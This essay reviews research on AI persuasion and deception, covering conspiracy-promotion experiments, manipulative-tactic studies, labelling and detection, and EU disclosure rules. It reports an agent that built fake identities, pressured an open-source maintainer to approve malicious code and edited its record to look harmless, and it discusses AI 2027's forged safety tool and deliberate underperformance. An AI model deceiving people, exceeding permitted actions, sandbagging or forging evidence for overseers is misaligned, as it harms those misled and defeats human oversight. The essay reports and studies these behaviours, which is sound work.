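Many newer tests of AI deception don't use people as targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including OpenDeception, in which AI agents interact with each other, and DeceptionBench, which examines models' reasoning in healthcare, economic and social scenarios. Such tests can show that a model tries to deceive, but not that a person would believe it.

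Using simulated people can also distort estimates of how often a model tries to manipulate people. When Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. They asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions, kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four debaters were more persuasive when arguing for their own position.

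This would be good news for AI safety. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AIs by having them debate each other in front of a human or a weaker model, which works only if refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

But the judge may have favoured the debaters' beliefs because it shared them. It chose the same side of a question in about 78–86% of its rulings, even though different models were arguing. Models trained on similar text may well hold similar views, so a debater arguing for its own position may often have been arguing for the judge's too. A second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated the ones that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the debates couldn't test whether lies about facts persuade.

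### Lies in a quiz

In a quiz run by Liu and colleagues, participants lost money if a persuader talked them into a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their accuracy more by misleading them than it raised it by telling them the truth. But people working alone already got 70.2% of the answers right, so honest advice could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points.

Dividing each change in accuracy by the largest change possible gives a fairer comparison. Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, correcting about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8). Its misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, reversing about 22% of the answers that would otherwise have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). The table shows this calculation for the other persuaders.

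| Persuader | Wrong answers corrected by honest arguments | Right answers spoiled by misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Paid human | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% |

By this measure, all three persuaders were more effective when telling the truth than when lying, probably because people who know an answer are harder to persuade than people who are guessing. The percentages are net effects, and DeepSeek's come from a separate experiment with partly different questions. Even so, each AI led people to get wrong more than a fifth of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, about twice the share for human persuaders.

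One possible reason people in the quiz grew warier of the AI is that they learned to recognise its repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices. Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count these, and it found about five per conversation with Claude and three per conversation with a human, although a count made by an AI may be unreliable.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo talked believers out of conspiracy theories, but it was usually arguing for the truth. Some of the same researchers later tested whether a model could be as persuasive when arguing for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified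 91% of the theories as false.

The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three rows come from separate experiments and the last three from a fourth. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
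| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and raised that to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Large drops in belief were more common than large increases, though. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

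These experiments had no control group. Costello and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that a neutral chat barely changes belief in conspiracy theories. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results don't show whether an AI could convert a firm sceptic.

The third row offers the best comparison between lying and telling the truth. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut its power to promote a theory by more than half. In about 15% of those conversations, it didn't really argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, so lying seems to have accounted for about a third of its persuasive effect. This may understate the effect of lying, because GPT-4o may have been more willing to defend theories that had some real evidence.

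The same instruction made no clear difference when GPT-4o argued against the theories. Lying apparently helps most when the facts contradict the model's position. But more lying isn't necessarily more persuasive. When promoting theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims of the three newer models in the table (41%) and had the largest effect, while Gemini 3 Pro made the most (89%) and had the smallest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the *Science* study also found that telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

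An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context, which researchers call paltering. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, almost exactly the average across all of them. Checking each claim would therefore miss much of the deception.

A fourth newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that usually won't spread conspiracy theories. But a model with goals of its own might refuse a user's request to lie and still lie when that served its goals.

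The false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, people had a second AI conversation in which they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But most people who are lied to don't get an immediate correction from someone who can identify the false claims. The researchers could provide one because they had arranged the deception.

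People were also more careful in public than in private. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants wrote social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share them. The proportion willing to publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it and rose by about 9 points when Claude or Grok promoted it, though the rise wasn't quite statistically significant. A committee member misled by an AI in private might be similarly reluctant to defend the false claim in front of colleagues.

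It isn't clear whether people liked the AI better when it misled them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted their theory higher for argument quality and new information. In a pooled analysis in the same paper, however, the AI that argued against the theories got better ratings overall.

### Pressure and guilt

Lying is only one way to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who had to form a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Gemini had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two funds. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency on some participants. For others, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

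In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to. But the two versions had about the same effect on people's views and behaviour. The extra manipulation seemed to help in only two cases. On investments, it more often strengthened a preference people already had, and on supplements, it more often got people to switch to the other product.

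Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. Fear and guilt may have put people off, but the correlations don't establish this, because a model may, for example, appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone.

The participants had less opportunity than usual to protect themselves from deception. In the policy experiments they couldn't leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the charities they could donate to and didn't want anyone looking them up. An official with a phone and a suspicious assistant would be harder to fool. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so they may not apply to everyone.

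### The maintainer who refused

The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade people, and often to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an AI agent that tried to deceive a real person without being told to, during a routine cybersecurity test at the institute in July 2026. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

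One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt left the agent with no apparent permitted way to succeed. But agents sometimes took unauthorised actions even when they had the instructions they needed.

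The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, the institute couldn't tell how far the model understood that its targets were real. If it thought they were fictional, its fake identities were closer to a broken promise in a game of Diplomacy than to fraud, though the maintainer was in the same position either way. Most of the details come from the institute, which declined Scientific American's interview requests but said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

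The incident is good evidence that a current model will sometimes deceive people when that helps with its task, but weak evidence about how often people would fall for it. Even if one maintainer in five would have given in, a refusal was still the most likely result. This maintainer was also well placed to resist, being able to read the code and having no reason to trust strangers rushing to get it approved.

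### Forged technical evidence

The most important lie in *AI 2027* is a piece of software, Agent-5's fake mind-reading tool, which experts examine. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the project's few alignment researchers have many copies of the older Agent-3, but can't trust them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

More testing wouldn't help them. Suppose one of the researchers thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool is a forgery. A genuine tool would pass every test, but so would a perfect forgery, so after 1,000 passes her estimate should still be 20%. If she instead assumes that a forgery would fail one test in 100, then 100 passes lower her estimate to about 8%, and 1,000 lower it to almost nothing. She can reason correctly from the results and still be wrong if she has underestimated the forger.

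None of the experiments described here gave experts forged technical evidence to examine. Participants judged quiz answers, conspiracy theories, policies, investments and supplements, usually in conversations of a few minutes. The closest case is the software maintainer, a single person who caught a stranger's fairly clumsy attempt at deception. The evidence therefore shows that AI can mislead ordinary people about things they can't easily check, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether AI could fool a team of specialists with months to investigate.

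Specialists would have some advantages. They could ask another company's AI to build a second tool, or refuse to rely on any tool that Agent-5 designed. To deceive them, an AI must also predict what they will check, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 predicts wrongly. It deliberately does badly on some tasks it expects researchers to use for comparison, but they use others. Correcting a false claim, however, requires somebody who knows the truth, and in November 2027 that may be only Agent-5.

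Kokotajlo and Lifland add that people who suspect a trick "sound like conspiracy theorists". Agent-5 would therefore be arguing against a suspicion. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI produced more of the very large changes in belief when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. But only about 2% of the theories in those experiments were rated as true, so the experiments can't show how easily an AI could talk people out of a correct suspicion.

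## Does knowing that a message comes from an AI reduce its effect?

In most experiments so far, labeling a message only as coming from an AI has made little or no difference to how much it persuades people. Lawmakers who worry about AI persuasion often propose labels, hoping that people will then give the messages less weight. Telling people what the AI is trying to achieve seems to reduce its influence more.

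### Labelling the source

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0).

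The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority that a plain label wouldn't. Gallegos and colleagues also point out that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people may accept from any source. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI messages start to sound more personal. That seems right, because readers would have little reason to defer to a life story like those the undisclosed Reddit bots invented if they knew it came from an AI.

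Labels made no clear difference in conversations about conspiracy theories either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. But "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a person. Only 45% of the people told this clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

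A later experiment with a more elaborate deception did find a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them about a COVID conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added typing delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. Belief in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought their partner was human.

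The measured gap may be too large, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted their partner was human, leaving about 182 in that group. If those 87 had moved only as much as the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the group's average would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If they hadn't moved at all, it would have been just under 9, still above the 7 points for people who knew.

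Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source of a message when it concerns their own health, and that they may have become more wary of AI since the earlier experiment. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, but it was still persuasive when they knew it was an AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label for live chatbots in the week before the EU's new disclosure rules took effect. They had a chatbot argue with 1,500 British adults, each about one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them almost no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group, including those without a label, already knew they were talking to an AI.

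Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether AI persuasion might become less effective as people learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. They call the evidence for this weak, citing the experiment on labelled messages.

### Trusting it less and being moved less

Labeling a message as AI-written can lower people's opinion of its source without changing how much the message persuades them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. The survey also describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, though this doesn't show that the arguments changed fewer minds.

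In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on advice about personal conflicts. Their 2,610 participants described a real dispute to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. A banner identifying the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect. A stronger warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust in the chatbot, but participants were about as convinced as without it that they were in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

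The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the title suggests. The strongest warnings lowered different measures of trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant but isn't very different from the drop in trust. The warnings had little effect on anything the experiment measured, but because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, it can't show how much the chatbot influenced people in the first place.

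A warning that gave people a reason to argue back worked better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans chosen because they held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to correct the belief. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

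This warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued more. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, so people can become harder to persuade without losing much trust in AI. The chatbot was trying to correct mistakes, so a defence against persuasion can also do harm. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* could use the same method by telling an official that a rival's AI was biased against her party.

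### Saying what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions. The chatbot was instructed to argue for a specific position, use facts and evidence, and not reveal that it was trying to persuade. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half the shift with the label alone. The disclosure seems to have reduced persuasion on all 60 policies.

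People in this group argued against the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also thought less of the campaign that researchers had told them was behind the chatbot, and supported stronger penalties for it. They didn't leave early, and after the two compulsory rounds they wrote slightly more messages than the people without a label. A real voter who read the same disclosure might close the window, so the disclosure could protect people even better outside an experiment.

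Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose would make many people suspicious, and an honest campaign's chatbot would have no such instructions to disclose. The effect might also wear off if people saw these notices every day, just as many people now ignore requests to accept cookies.

In the experiments before real elections, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their preferences. In the writing-assistant experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias made no difference. Perhaps people can resist an argument more easily than a suggestion for finishing their own sentence.

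The wording of a disclosure matters too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested shopping chatbots that steered 2,012 people towards sponsored products. Some participants saw labels like those in online shops. When the researchers later explained the manipulation, sales of the sponsored products fell by 5 percentage points among these participants, about as much as among people who had seen no disclosure. Shoppers had apparently learned very little from the labels about what the chatbot was doing.

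### Can people recognise an AI?

Without a label, people have to judge for themselves whether they are talking to an AI, and most aren't good at it. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) cites a large online game in which people chatted briefly with a stranger and guessed whether it was human. They were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the stranger was a bot, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

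The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a machine can pass as a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, claim that language models now can. They propose that a machine passes unless judges take it for the human significantly less than half the time. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that no machine should be taken for the human more than half the time. A perfect imitation would leave judges guessing, so a higher rate suggests that they are relying on misleading signs of humanity.

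Practice makes a large difference to how well people detect AI-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort non-fiction articles into human and AI writing. Four people who didn't use AI for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabelled 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though they felt confident. They took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought that people made fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, when people actually make more.

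Five people who often used AI for writing did much better without any training. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They noticed formulaic structures, vaguely optimistic endings and words that AI overuses. But one of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of another 30 that it wrote with instructions to sound human. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other four still recognised most of these articles.

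### Detectors and false accusations

Russell and colleagues also ran the articles through detection software.

| Method | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | AI articles caught when o1-pro had instructions to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five frequent users | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars, on its strict setting | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |

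These results date from early 2025, and both the detectors and the models have changed since. The rates for human articles are also rough, because there were only 150 articles. GPTZero's 0.7% reflects a single mistake, and even a method that made no mistakes on 150 articles could have a true error rate of up to about 2%.

Even a low error rate leads to many false accusations when AI text is rare. Suppose a government receives 10,000 letters about a new law, and an AI wrote 100 of them. A detector with GPTZero's overall rates would catch about 85 of the AI letters. It would also flag 0.7% of the 9,900 human letters, or about 69. People would therefore have written nearly half of the flagged letters. The table shows how this share changes as AI letters become more common.

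| AI letters out of 10,000 | Share of flagged letters by people, at GPTZero's rates | Share of flagged letters by people, at Pangram's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 2% |

A government could reasonably use such a detector to estimate how many letters came from AI, after correcting for the detector's known errors, but it shouldn't reject a particular letter because of the result.

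A developer can watermark a model's text by making the model favour certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect. This requires the developer's cooperation, so it is little help against a propagandist who runs an open model without a watermark. Rewriting the text can also weaken the pattern. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote something.

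### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the main law on disclosure, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force six days earlier, kept this date while postponing other parts of the Act. The table lists the main duties, as described in FEDIL's *AI Act update* and Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

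| Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Anyone covered who publishes a deepfake of a real person | Disclose that AI was involved | 2 August 2026 |
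| Anyone covered who publishes AI text on matters of public interest without an editor's sign-off | Disclose that AI was involved | 2 August 2026 |

The delay until December applies only to marking output, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

None of these duties requires a chatbot's operator to disclose what it is trying to persuade people of, which is the information that made the difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A separate EU regulation makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but it doesn't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it would be a better model for chatbot rules. They add that an operator could lie about a chatbot's purpose, so the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

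In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, such a rule would have exposed OpenBrain's secret instructions telling Safer-4 to improve public sentiment. It would do much less against Agent-5. Everyone who talks to Agent-5 already knows that it is an AI, so a label would add no information, and its reputation as an extremely capable AI is a large part of why they listen. A statement of purpose would mislead them, because OpenBrain's leaders would sincerely but wrongly write that Agent-5 was there to help.

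### An AI on your side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2025 reply to *AI 2027* that people could have defensive AI of their own. On this view, an official facing a superhuman persuader might have an assistant that checked the persuader's claims, supplied the missing arguments and told her when she was being steered. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply on LessWrong as *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* to comment on it.

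The objection is that the assistant would have to be about as capable as the persuader. If Agent-5 presents a fake mind-reading tool that passes every test, an assistant that can't understand the tool can only report that it passed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin himself described how such a gap might grow. If all AIs improve exponentially, an assistant half as capable as the persuader remains half as capable. If progress is faster than exponential, the assistant might fall to a quarter and then a tenth of the persuader's ability.

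She would also need to trust the assistant. Agent-5 might have built an assistant that came from OpenBrain, and a rival's assistant might make a deal with Agent-5, as the Chinese AI does in the race ending. An assistant running on her own computer would be harder for either company to control, but would probably be less capable.

An assistant might still help the official without matching all of the persuader's abilities. Recognising that a chatbot is arguing for a particular policy is much easier than refuting its argument, and the disclosure experiment suggests that knowing this could halve the effect. However, participants in that experiment saw the chatbot's real instructions, whereas an assistant would have to guess the persuader's. If it warned about every adviser who made a recommendation, the official would soon stop reading its warnings.
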